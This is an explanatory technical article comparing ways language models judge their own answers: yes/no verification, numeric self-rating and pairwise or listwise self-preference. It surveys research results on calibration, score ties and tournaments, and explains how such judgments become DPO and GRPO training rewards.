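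Results on other tasks give little reason to expect verification to work by default. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.61 for P(True) across three models. Asking Gemini for a confidence number gave an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.51 for P(True). *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared P(True), stated confidence and agreement among samples on 50 graduate-level science questions and found none of them reliable alone. Anyone who wants to use P(True) should first test it on questions with known answers, using the same model, task and prompt.

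### Asking for a score

A rating prompt needs a scale and usually a rubric, which defines what the judge should look for. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) uses a rubric with five scores, each from 0 to 9, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The last two only describe the answer, so a higher score on them isn't necessarily better. Such a rubric can record differences that a true/false question misses, such as when two answers are both correct but only one is easy to follow.

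Suppose the judge rates the coat answers on overall quality and gives A 8, B 8, C 7 and D 4. The ratings separate A from C, which the true/false verdicts didn't. But they tie A with B and rank B's wrong price above C's right one, because the judge gives too much weight to clear writing.

When a judge gives two answers the same score, the probabilities it assigned to each possible score may still differ. Suppose it gives answer A a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 9, and answer B a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 7. The most likely score is 8 for both, but the averages are 8.4 and 7.6. *TrustJudge* (2025) proves that a single whole-number score can discard such differences and proposes scoring from the full set of probabilities.

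### Why so many ratings tie

A finer scale helps less than its number of values suggests, because judges use only a few of them. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three models judge the same 15,406 responses in several formats. They measured each format's useful resolution as 1 divided by the probability that two random responses get the same score. If that probability is 10%, the format has the same resolution as a scale with ten equally used levels.

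| Format | Equally used levels | Questions with a tie for the top score |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | about 2 | 77–78% |
| 1 to 5 | 3 to 4 | 60–66% |
| 0 to 100 | 7 to 10 | 40–47% |

On the 0 to 100 scale, the judges used no more than 37 of the 101 possible values, and between 75% and nearly 100% of their scores were multiples of five.

These judges rated other models' responses, about four per question. Answers sampled from a single model are often more alike, so ties could be even more common in self-rating. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored responses from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and 67% of pairs of responses to the same prompt tied. Both experiments used printed scores, and using the probabilities of the possible scores instead would break many of the ties.

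Scores also bunch near the top of the scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that the better of two responses often scored above 8 out of 10 and the worse one only slightly lower, and attributes this to most responses looking good on their own. Repeating a rating with a different random seed could change the score, and when scores are this close, a one-point change can reverse a ranking.

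### A scale that moves

The same score can mean different things from different judges, because some are harsher than others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had several models mark the same 977 exam essays, each on a 1,000-point scale. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human marks and the harshest 189 below. This matters less when one model with one prompt gives all the scores, because constant harshness doesn't change the ranking. But when a model keeps rating itself during training, its harshness can shift as its weights change, so the problem matters more.

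The judges also compressed the scale. Their scores averaged 62 points above the human marks for the weakest fifth of the essays and 216 points below for the strongest fifth, so subtracting a constant from every score can't correct the error.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that judges weren't fully consistent when the rating scale changed. Across six benchmarks, their scores agreed best with people's on a scale from 0 to 5 and worst on a scale from 0 to 10, so the common practice of rating out of 10 may be a poor default.

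### Can a model predict how a judge will rate it?

Zhang and colleagues argue that the ability to rate one's own work is largely present in base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. They gave Qwen3-4B-Base a few examples of the format, had it answer open-ended questions and rate its answers, and compared its ratings with those of GPT-5.4. On one test set, 77% of GPT-5.4's scores were among the five digits to which the base model gave the highest probability, compared with the 50% expected if five of the ten digits were picked at random.

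But a model could beat 50% without telling a good answer from a bad one, because judges use some scores far more than others and it could always favor those. The base model's ratings did match GPT-5.4's best in the middle of the scale and worse at the extremes. When it wrongly described the AK-47 as a bullpup rifle, a type with the magazine behind the trigger, it rated its answer 8 for both helpfulness and correctness, while GPT-5.4 gave the answer 2 for helpfulness and 1 for correctness.

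Better evidence comes from how quickly the ratings improved. The researchers alternated reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on GPT-5.4's scores, restricting the fine-tuning to the score tokens so that it wouldn't directly alter the answers. The 77% rose to 88% with only 160 questions, but GPT-5.4 scored about 19,200 answers, because the model wrote eight answers to each question in each of 15 rounds.

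The improvement also held when Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were the judges, so the model hadn't only learned GPT-5.4's way of judging. But all three judges are language models, and the experiment didn't test whether the ratings matched people's.

### What a choice leaves out

The table compares the three methods for n candidate answers.

| | Self-preference | Self-verification | Self-rating |
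|---|---|---|---|
| What the judge sees | Two or more answers together | One answer | One answer |
| What it returns | The best answer | A true/false verdict or a probability | A score |
| Can it say "all wrong"? | Only if the prompt offers that option | Yes | Only with a cut-off score |
| Do results compare across questions? | No | Yes, if the judge is well calibrated | Yes, if the judge uses the scale consistently |
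| Does the order of the answers matter? | Yes | No | No |
| Calls | 1 for a list, n − 1 for a knockout, up to n(n − 1) for a round robin | n, times the number of repeats | n, times the number of repeats |

Judges don't need a shared rating scale to choose between two answers. To prefer A to B, a judge only has to recognize that the second 25% applies to a lower price. It doesn't have to decide whether A deserves an 8 or a 9, so a harsh judge can make the same choice as a lenient one.

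A choice doesn't measure an answer's absolute quality. B could beat D by as wide a margin as A beats the other three, so a program can't use the margin to decide when to withhold an answer.

*Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models* proposes a hybrid for this reason. The model first chooses among its candidate answers. The program then discards the score from that choice and prompts the model separately to judge whether the chosen answer is correct. Kapikiran and colleagues compared the hybrid with the choice alone on their newer models. Both methods returned the same answers, so only the confidence scores differed. The hybrid's score predicted correctness better in 14 of 15 combinations of model and question set. With Google's Gemma 4 E4B on TruthfulQA, it raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.73.

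Adding "none of the above" to the list of candidates takes less computation but is less dependable if the judge has to pick it. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply because the models were reluctant to choose it. A program can instead take the best real candidate and treat the probability of "none of the above" as a warning. In tests by Kapikiran and colleagues, that probability predicted correctness better than the choice's own score in 13 of 15 combinations.

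A score that works across questions may still be poor at ranking answers to the same question. In Landesberg's data, 74% of the variation in GPT-5's ratings was between prompts, and only 26% was between responses to the same prompt. The ratings correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 once differences between prompts were removed. An AUROC calculated over many questions has the same weakness, because a judge can score well by giving low marks to answers to hard questions, even if it can't tell the four coat answers apart well enough to pick one.

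## Which method picks out the better answer more often?

A fair test gives the judge several answers to the same question and counts how often it picks a correct one. In the most recent tests of this kind, models did better when they compared their answers than when they rated each one alone, usually by 4 to 10 points. Results from older tests are less consistent, and in one large set, comparing answers did no better than picking at random.

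### Rating one answer or two on the same scale

*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) came closest to changing only the form of judgment. It introduced V1-Infer, the pairwise method that CAPS later changed to use less compute, and tested it against self-rating. In both methods, the model reasons step by step and then rates correctness from 1 to 10. The model sees and rates one answer at a time in self-rating, while in V1-Infer it sees two together and rates both, and the answer with the higher rating wins.

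V1-Infer counts as self-preference even though the judge returns numbers, because the program uses them only to decide which answer won and by how much. Both methods use the same scale, so a difference in results can't come from one having finer scores than the other.

The size of a win matters in V1-Infer. A 9 against a 3 tells the program more than a 6 against a 5, so each comparison gets a weight:

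$$w_{ij} = \max\left(\frac{|r_i - r_j|}{9},\ 0.1\right)$$

Here rᵢ and rⱼ are the two ratings, and 9 is the largest possible difference between them. The minimum of 0.1 matters only for ties, since a difference of one point already gives a weight of 0.11. A candidate's score is its weighted win rate:

$$\mu_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\, v_{ij}}{\sum_j w_{ij}}$$

The result vᵢⱼ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Suppose the judge compares the coat answers as follows:

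| Comparison | Ratings | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 9 and 3 | 6/9 |
| A against C | 9 and 6 | 3/9 |
| B against C | 6 and 5 | 1/9 |
| B against D | 5 and 3 | 2/9 |
| C against D | 7 and 2 | 5/9 |

B wins two of its three comparisons and C wins only one, so a plain win rate puts B's wrong price ahead of C's right one. But B won narrowly and lost heavily. Its weighted win rate is (1 + 2) / (6 + 1 + 2), or 0.33, while C's is 5 / (3 + 1 + 5), or 0.56, which puts C ahead. The weighting helps here because the judge's scores were close when it was wrong. If the judge had mistakenly given B a 9 and C a 2, the same formula would have given that error more weight.

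The program chooses pairs as in a Swiss-system chess tournament, where players with similar records meet and nobody drops out. It starts with random pairs and makes sure that every candidate is compared with at least two others. It then sorts the candidates by score and uses the remaining comparisons on neighbours in the ranking, where the order is least certain. With 16 candidates, Singh and colleagues allowed 16, 32 or 48 comparisons, while a full round robin would take 120. They used the same settings for every model and benchmark.

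### What V1-Infer gained

The table shows how many points V1-Infer gained over self-rating when both methods judged 16 candidates per problem. GPT-OSS-20B is an open-weight model from OpenAI, and HMMT is a mathematics competition for school students.

| Benchmark | Problems | Lead with GPT-OSS-20B | Lead with Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programming) | 165 | +7.3 | +6.7 |
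| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 279 | +8.6 | +4.3 |
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 30 | +10.0 | +6.7 |

The largest gain, 10 percentage points on HMMT, is the weakest evidence because it amounts to only three problems. On CodeContests, GPT-OSS-20B went from 66.1% to 73.3%, which is 12 more problems solved.

V1-Infer also beat self-rating on SWE-bench Lite, a more practical test made up of 300 reported faults in real Python software. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each fault, then judged them using only the fault report and the changed lines, without running any code. Taking the first patch fixed 26.3% of the faults, choosing by self-rating fixed 28.3% and choosing by V1-Infer fixed 33.3%.

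These figures don't account for the number of model calls. Rating 16 answers takes 16 calls, while V1-Infer made up to 48, each comparing two answers. V1-Infer still led when Singh and colleagues gave each method 64 calls, including those used to write the answers. V1-Infer used 16 answers and 48 comparisons, and self-rating used 32 answers and 32 ratings. Across the programming benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 45% with V1-Infer and 33% with self-rating.

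Equal calls still don't mean equal computation, since the judge read 96 answers in the 48 comparisons and only 32 in the ratings. With the same 64 calls, the model could also have rated each of the original 16 answers three times instead of writing and rating 16 more. Averaging the three ratings, much as Zhao and colleagues did with repeated yes/no checks, would break many ties. Without that test, it isn't clear how much of the 12-point lead comes from seeing two answers together and how much from judging each answer six times on average.

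Some of the lead also comes from choosing the pairs well. Singh and colleagues reported at ICML 2026 that Swiss pairing beat random pairing by 6.1 points with GPT-OSS-20B on LiveCodeBench v6, at 48 comparisons. In their earlier preprint, they reported a difference of 3.8 points. A program that compared random pairs would therefore gain less than the table shows.

### Why the single ratings failed

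Singh and colleagues attribute much of the difference to ratings that bunch at the top of the scale. On one programming problem, only 4 of 16 solutions were correct, but the judge gave 12 of the 16 a 10. Self-rating then picked a solution that was too slow for large inputs. When the judge compared two solutions together, it identified that one used a much faster algorithm. On another problem, the only correct solution got an 8 and a wrong one got a 10, so breaking ties wouldn't have helped. The correct solution still won all its comparisons.

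Ties may also explain why self-rating barely improved on taking the first patch in SWE-bench Lite, because a program that sorts patches with equal scores leaves them in their original order. In three of the five examples that Singh and colleagues discuss, self-rating picked the first patch, and most of the remaining patches stayed in the order the model wrote them.

In one of these examples, the plotting library Matplotlib failed to save a figure if its legend could be dragged with the mouse. The fault was in code that legends share with other draggable items. Self-rating picked a patch that changed only the code for legends, while V1-Infer picked one that changed the shared code. Each patch could look reasonable alone, but the difference in scope is easier to notice when both are visible.

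Comparing answers can also mislead the judge. For a bug in the web framework Django, self-rating picked a short, correct patch, while V1-Infer picked a longer one that changed two files and broke something else. Singh and colleagues suggest that the longer patch looked more thorough beside the short one. If this happens often, a model trained on its own comparisons could learn to write longer answers.

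Comparing answers and rating them singly also gave different results when used within recursive self-aggregation, a procedure in which a model repeatedly reads four of its answers and writes a new one based on them. Singh and colleagues added a step that kept the best 8 of 16 answers after every second round. On AIME 2025, keeping the answers that won their comparisons brought accuracy to 93.3%, and high accuracy came sooner than with the original procedure. Keeping the answers with the highest single ratings slowed progress compared with having no selection step.

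### How much of the difference comes from ties?

In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) had the same judges score, compare and rank the same texts, and counted the ties. The texts described flights of a simulated lunar lander, including its position, speed and fuel use, and how the flight ended. The judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash, hadn't written the descriptions or flown the lander, so this is not self-evaluation. The experiment still isolates the form of judgment, because the simulator's own reward showed which flight was better.

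The judges scored each of 2,046 descriptions from 0 to 10 and ranked them in groups, which gave verdicts on 6,792 pairs. They also compared 823 pairs directly, in both orders. The table shows how often the verdicts matched the simulator, counting ties as half right.

| Judge | Scores | Rankings | Direct comparisons | Pairs with tied scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% | 47% |
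| Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% | 50% |

Flash, the stronger judge, was better at ranking but worse at scoring. It gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, which together made up about half of its scores. Its rankings left only 2.7% of pairs tied.

These figures give a rough estimate of how much the ties lowered accuracy. For Flash-Lite, the tied pairs contribute half of 47%, or 23.5 points, to the 57.1%. The other 33.6 points come from the 53% of pairs with different scores, so the judge was right on about 63% of those, close to the 64.3% it achieved by ranking. The same calculation for Flash gives about 61%, further below its 65.7% from ranking.

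If ties explained the whole difference between ranking and scoring, the two methods would be equally accurate on pairs with different scores. Ranking would then have to be right on about 65% of Flash-Lite's tied pairs, which is plausible because it was right on 64% of pairs overall. For Flash, it would have to be right on 71% of tied pairs, well above its overall accuracy, even though a judge probably gives equal scores to the answers that are hardest to tell apart. Ties could explain most of the difference for Flash-Lite, but probably not all of it for Flash.

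Other setups might lose less to ties, because Yu's judges printed whole numbers with very little reasoning beforehand.

Comparison helped most when one flight was clearly better, where it was 10 to 15 points more accurate than scoring. When two flights were nearly equal, all the formats were close to chance. If a program compares only its two closest candidates at the end of a tournament, the result of that comparison will probably be unreliable.

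The low overall accuracy is partly due to the simulator's reward. When one flight ended in a crash and the other didn't, the rankings were essentially perfect. But when one lander had come to rest and the other had run out of time, the judges' rankings matched the reward only 62% to 66% of the time. In 76% of those timeouts, the lander was already standing still on both legs, and the simulator withheld the landing bonus only because the engines were still firing slightly. The judges' instructions didn't mention that rule.

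### Four methods on the same mathematics questions

Older experiments used weaker judges and found no consistent winner. In 2024, Song and colleagues tested 21 base models on GSM8K. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and judged them in four ways:

- the probability of the word "Correct", without written reasoning
- a written yes/no verdict after brief reasoning
- a written score from 1 to 10 after brief reasoning
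- a knockout tournament of pairwise comparisons

The first two are forms of self-verification. For each method, Song and colleagues kept the answers that the judge favoured and measured how much more accurate these were than the full set of answers. The table shows this generation-verification gap, in points, for five of the models.

| Model | Accuracy before selection | Probability of "Correct" | Yes/no verdict | Score | Tournament |
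|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 7B | 53.2% | +7.4 | +4.1 | +1.8 | +3.6 |
| Qwen-1.5 14B | 63.9% | −5.6 | +1.8 | +1.7 | +3.2 |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 74.6% | +4.8 | +3.6 | +2.5 | +6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.7% | +6.8 | +3.3 | +2.7 | −0.4 |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 61.0% | +7.5 | +2.3 | +3.6 | +7.8 |

The probability of "Correct" gave the largest gap for 13 of the 21 models, the tournament for six, the yes/no verdict for two and the score for none. The tournament gave a larger gap than the score for 14 models. However, the probability of "Correct" and the tournament each made the selected answers worse for three models. The yes/no verdict and the score brought smaller improvements but almost never made the selected answers worse.

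These results aren't a fair comparison of the methods, because each method kept a different share of the answers. The probability method kept the top fifth for each question. The tournament ran for five rounds, so it kept one answer in 32. The score method kept every answer rated 8 or above, and since 10 was the most common score, it can't have been very selective. Picking only the highest-rated answer would have been a stricter test of self-rating.

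Making tournaments longer also brought diminishing gains. In later rounds, the judge has already picked more of the remaining wrong answers by mistake, so its errors matter more. The order of the answers had a modest effect. On average, the judges preferred the first answer 56% of the time.

Combining the methods helped because they made different mistakes. For Qwen-2 7B, the probability of "Correct" gave a gap of 4.7 points, the yes/no verdict 2.4 and the score 2.0. Keeping only the answers that passed all three tests gave a gap of 5.5 points, though some of the gain may come from keeping fewer answers.

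### Larger models recover more of their errors

The gap in points can understate how well a model judges answers, because a model that is already right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points. Song and colleagues therefore also calculated a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest possible gain. If 60% of the answers to a question are right, the largest possible gain is 40 points, so a gain of 10 points is a relative gap of 25%.

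For some methods, the relative gap grew with the model's training computation. With the score method on GSM8K, it rose from about 3% for the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model to 15% for the 72-billion one, although the 7-billion model did slightly worse than the 4-billion one. The gap in points showed no clear trend. Song and colleagues suggest that the relative gap grows in proportion to the logarithm of training computation, but they didn't reliably see this pattern in models trained to follow instructions.

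On four-by-four sudoku puzzles, only a few of the largest models gained anything from checking their own solutions. Checking should be easier than solving, since it only requires looking for repeated digits in the rows, columns and boxes. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and the solutions it selected were correct 17 percentage points more often. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models' training data included examples of people checking mathematics but very few of people checking sudoku.

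### A choice from a list against separate yes/no questions

*Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models* compares self-preference and self-verification more directly. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, had models write four answers to each question. For self-preference, the model saw the whole list and picked an answer. For self-verification, it saw each answer separately, and the program returned the one with the highest probability of "Yes". Neither method allowed any written reasoning.

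| Model and task | Choice from the list | Separate yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L, TruthfulQA | 58.3% | 59.1% |
| GPT-3, TruthfulQA | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| PaLM 2-L, summaries of Reddit posts | 70.2% | 68.7% |

Choosing among answers picked the better one more often in two of the three tests. The only large difference was with GPT-3, at about 36 of 817 questions. With PaLM 2-L, choosing did worse on TruthfulQA by seven questions. The 1.5-point lead for choosing on summaries means little, because the separate model that graded them agreed with people only 71% of the time.

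The order of the listed answers had little effect on these results. Averaging PaLM 2-L's choice over all 24 possible orders raised its accuracy on TruthfulQA by only 0.6 points, so a single shuffled list may be enough for picking one of a few short answers.

Self-verification was much better at predicting whether the picked answer was correct. For PaLM 2-L on TruthfulQA, the yes/no probability had an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.53 for the score from the choice. A hybrid of the two methods also reached 0.74, and adding "None of the above" raised it to 0.75. The hybrid needs just one more call than the choice alone, so it adds little computation to a program that must sometimes decline to answer.

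*IPO* uses self-verification to produce preference pairs. The judge sees one answer at a time and replies yes or no to a question about its quality. The program ranks the answers by the probability of "yes", and pairs of the ranked answers become training data for DPO. The trained models performed about as well as models trained on preferences from leading reward models. This result supports using yes/no probabilities to produce preferences, but it isn't evidence for self-preference, because the judge never compares two answers.

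### When choosing was no better than chance

The strongest evidence against self-preference comes from Jiang and colleagues, who compared a model's choice among its own answers with a random pick from them. Averaged over the models, letting the model choose lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on GSM8K and 1.0 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and barely changed it on TruthfulQA. Some models had much larger drops, such as Llama 2 7B, which answered 37.1% of the TriviaQA questions correctly with a random pick and only 20.2% when it chose.

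Jiang and colleagues also had the models rate each answer separately and picked the one with the highest rating, but the results were much the same. The models seem to have had trouble judging their answers whatever the method.

Several features of the experiment made a gain hard to find. The models chose only once from a short list. If a reply didn't contain a valid choice, the researchers gave it the score of the worst candidate, although this usually affected fewer than 5% of replies. The best models also had little room to improve. GPT-4 Turbo was right on GSM8K 93.6% of the time with a random pick and 94.3% when it chose for itself. Llama 2 70B gained 2.2 points on GSM8K, which could have arisen by chance, but a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that there is no advantage.

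Song and colleagues tested five of the same base models on the same benchmark, which allows a rough comparison:

| Base model | One choice from a list (Jiang and colleagues) | Five-round tournament (Song and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −0.6 | +1.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | +1.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | +2.2 | +5.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | −3.6 | +4.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | +1.1 | +2.0 |

All five models gained more from the tournament than from a single listwise choice. The tournament drew on a larger pool of answers and involved many small decisions instead of one, but the prompts also differed, so the table can't show exactly why the gains were larger. A poor result from a single listwise choice therefore doesn't mean the model can't use comparisons.

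### What changed by 2026

V1-Infer also does better than a single answer. On the hard problems in LiveCodeBench v6, GPT-OSS-20B was right 40.2% of the time with a single answer and 63.9% with V1-Infer. It gained 15.4 points on medium problems, and it was already right 99.3% of the time on easy ones. Singh and colleagues therefore found a large gain in the kind of comparison where Jiang and colleagues usually found none.

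Stronger models are probably part of the explanation. Even in the older tests, the best models tended to gain a little from choosing, while the weakest lost. But size alone can't be the reason, because the Qwen3 model that gained from V1-Infer has only 4 billion parameters, while the Llama models that gained little or nothing have 70 billion. Newer models have had much more training in long, step-by-step reasoning, which a judge can use to trace a program or redo a calculation. The conference version of *V1* also reports that most of the gain remains when the model comparing the answers is smaller than the one that wrote them.

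Asking an older model to reason before giving its verdict wasn't enough. Jiang and colleagues already included worked reasoning in their GSM8K prompts, and adding it for TriviaQA and a test of instruction-following made little difference to the Llama 2 chat models. Doubling or tripling the number of worked examples helped somewhat, but inconsistently. Improvement seems to depend on how well the model reasons rather than on whether it is prompted to reason.

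How well a model chooses also depends on how plausible the wrong answers are. Jiang and colleagues replaced wrong TriviaQA answers with correct answers to other questions, and multiplied or divided wrong GSM8K answers by 100. Every model tested on GSM8K then chose more accurately, and on TriviaQA the models beat a random pick by a wide margin. The models could recognise absurd answers but not their own plausible mistakes. In programming, two plausible solutions often differ in something the judge can check, such as speed or the handling of an empty input, which may be one reason V1-Infer did well there.

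Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. A useful experiment would have an older and a newer model judge the same candidate answers, once with a single listwise choice and once with 48 comparisons. This would show how much of the improvement comes from better judges and how much from more comparisons.

### Factual questions

When a model checks a fact rather than a calculation, there may be no steps to work through. Song and colleagues argue that a model either learned a fact in training or didn't, so asking it to verify its answer adds little. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Qwen-2 72B answered 41% correctly, and selecting answers by the probability it gave to "Correct" raised that by only 0.3 points. The gain was below 1 point for every Qwen-2 model, and for some other models selection lowered accuracy.

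But Song and colleagues tried only that one method on factual questions. Jiang and colleagues' two significant gains were both on TriviaQA, where choosing raised Llama 2 70B's score from 53.2% to 56.4% and GPT-3.5's from 67.1% to 69.2%. For GPT-3, choosing beat separate yes/no questions by the widest margin on TruthfulQA, which is also a factual test. Showing a model the alternatives may lead it to use information that it doesn't use when judging one answer alone, though these experiments used different models and questions.

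The 2026 evidence is mixed too. In *V1*, comparing answers beat rating them on tasks that included medical questions, with gains of up to 10 points across all its benchmarks. But a model can pick an answer without detecting whether it is true, as Gemma's confidence scores on TruthfulQA showed. If the model has learned a common misconception, all its candidate answers may repeat it, leaving no better one to pick.

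## How is a model's choice turned into a training reward?

Choosing among several answers takes extra model calls for every question. Training on the choices can remove the need for these calls, if the model learns to give on its first attempt the answer it would have chosen. The two main methods are DPO, which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, and GRPO, which trains on a reward for each answer in a group. A simpler method trains the model to copy the answers it chose.

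### Copying the chosen answer

The program samples several answers to each question, has the model pick the best, and fine-tunes the model on the winners as if a person had written them. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, describe this as finding the model π that maximizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi(y_i^{\text{best}} \mid x_i)$$

Here xᵢ is one of n questions, yᵢᵇᵉˢᵗ is the chosen answer to it, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes answer y to question x. On the coat question, the model learns to write A. The program discards the losing answers, so the model doesn't learn that D was worse than B.

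### Preferred and rejected answers in DPO

DPO also uses the losing answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed it for preferences collected from people, but the formula works the same way when the model supplies the preferences. Training minimizes this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log q(y_w) - \beta \log q(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad q(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

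- x is the question, y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one.
- π_θ is the model in training, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before training.
- β is a positive number that controls how far the model may move from the frozen copy.
- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability.
- 𝔼 is the average over all the pairs.

The ratio q(y) is the model's current probability of answer y divided by its probability at the start of training. The answer's score is β log q(y), and σ turns the difference between two answers' scores into a probability that the preferred answer wins. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with scores computed from the model's own probabilities.

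Suppose the judge preferred A to B. Before training, both ratios are 1 and both scores are 0, so the formula gives A a 50% chance of winning and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of A and halves that of B. With β at 0.1, the difference between the scores is 0.1 × (log 2 − log 0.5), or 0.14. A's chance of winning rises to 53% and the loss falls to 0.63. With β at 0.5, the same change would give A a 67% chance. With a larger β, a smaller change in the probabilities is therefore enough to reach the same loss, which keeps the model closer to where it started.

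Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, most strongly when the current scores rank the rejected answer higher. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate. But the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability drops by a larger factor.

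The program must also select which pairs to train on. In the earlier coat comparisons, every pair except B and C had a clear winner. It could train only on A over D, the pair with the widest gap, or on all five clear pairs. With all five, A is preferred three times, D is rejected three times, and B and C each win once and lose once. One of those pairs trains the model to prefer 80 dollars to 70, although both are wrong.

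### Rewards within a group in GRPO

GRPO works on the whole group of candidates at once. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it with rewards from a separately trained model. For each question, the program samples G answers and gives each a reward rᵢ, then computes an advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The only change from the advantage formula given at the start is the division by the standard deviation ("std"), which measures how widely the rewards spread around their average. The model then trains to maximize

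$$\mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\text{mean}_{i}\ \text{mean}_{t}\ u_{i,t}\Big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

$$u_{i,t} = \min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\Big)$$

The first formula averages uᵢ,ₜ over the tokens t of each answer, then over the G answers i. The ratio ρᵢ,ₜ is the probability the model now gives to token t of answer i, divided by the probability it gave that token when it wrote the answer. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is a small number such as 0.2. With ε = 0.2, if a token in A had a probability of 0.50 and A has a positive advantage, raising that probability above 0.60 doesn't improve the training objective any further until the model samples new answers. If the answer has a negative advantage instead, lowering the probability below 0.40 brings no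 further improvement. D_KL measures how far the model has moved from the frozen copy π_ref, and β sets the size of the penalty for this.

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If answer C has a positive advantage, training makes its muddled steps more likely as well as its correct price.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. Ratings of 8, 8, 8 and 7 produce the same advantages as ratings of 10, 10, 10 and 0, and win rates of 0.55, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.45 produce the same advantages as 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. So when the answers are nearly equal and the judge's verdicts are mostly noise, the noise can influence training as much as a clear preference would. Niu, He and colleagues (2026) note in *From Absolute to Relative* that some versions of GRPO leave out the division.

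GRPO also samples new answers from the model as it improves, whereas DPO in its basic form uses a fixed set of answers written before training. *DeepSeekMath* tested the effect of fresh samples by fine-tuning a model on its own answers that matched an answer key. Fresh samples made little difference early on but gave a clear advantage later, when the model had moved away from its starting point. DPO can use fresh samples too. In one method that Ou and colleagues tested, the model being trained compares its newest answers, and DPO trains it on the results.

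### The coat answers as rewards

The table applies GRPO to the earlier invented judgments of the coat answers. The win rates come from the round robin, the verdicts and ratings from the less careful judge, and the true labels from an answer key. Each cell lists the reward, then the advantage.

| Candidate | Win rate | Verdict | Rating | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (75 dollars, clear) | 1 → +1.41 | 1 → +0.58 | 8 → +0.76 | 1 → +1 |
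| B (80 dollars) | 0.5 → 0 | 1 → +0.58 | 8 → +0.76 | 0 → −1 |
| C (75 dollars, muddled) | 0.5 → 0 | 1 → +0.58 | 7 → +0.15 | 1 → +1 |
| D (70 dollars) | 0 → −1.41 | 0 → −1.73 | 4 → −1.68 | 0 → −1 |

For the win rates, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.354, so A's advantage is 0.5 / 0.354, or 1.41. (Some programs use a slightly different standard deviation, which would make it 1.22.)

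All three of the model's own signals correctly encourage A and discourage D, but they differ on B and C. The win rates neither encourage nor discourage B or C, so the model doesn't learn that 80 dollars is wrong or that C's price is right. The verdicts encourage B's wrong price as strongly as A's right one. The ratings encourage B five times as strongly as C.

The judge's mistakes in this example are invented, so it doesn't show that win rates are generally safer. If the judge instead ranked B first, then A, C and D, the win rates would be 1 for B, 2/3 for A, 1/3 for C and 0 for D, with advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. B would then be reinforced more strongly than it was under the mistaken verdict, and the model would learn to avoid C, even though C is correct.

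A listwise choice gives a cruder signal than pairwise comparisons. If the judge picks A from the list, the natural rewards are 1 for A and 0 for the rest, which gives A an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. C is right but gets the same penalty as the two wrong answers. Pairwise comparisons take more compute, but they can separate the runner-up from the worst answer.

### Using win rates in practice

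Ou and colleagues' SERL is a direct example, because the model being trained both writes the answers and compares them. The model judges each pair of answers several times, swapping their order half the time, and each answer's share of wins becomes its reward in GRPO.

To discourage long answers, Ou and colleagues count a win only if the winner's length is within 20% of the loser's. They multiply each counted win by the loser's length divided by the winner's. If a 100-word answer beats a 110-word answer, it counts as 1.1 wins. If the 110-word answer wins, it counts as 0.91. They also leave out the penalty for drifting from the frozen copy.

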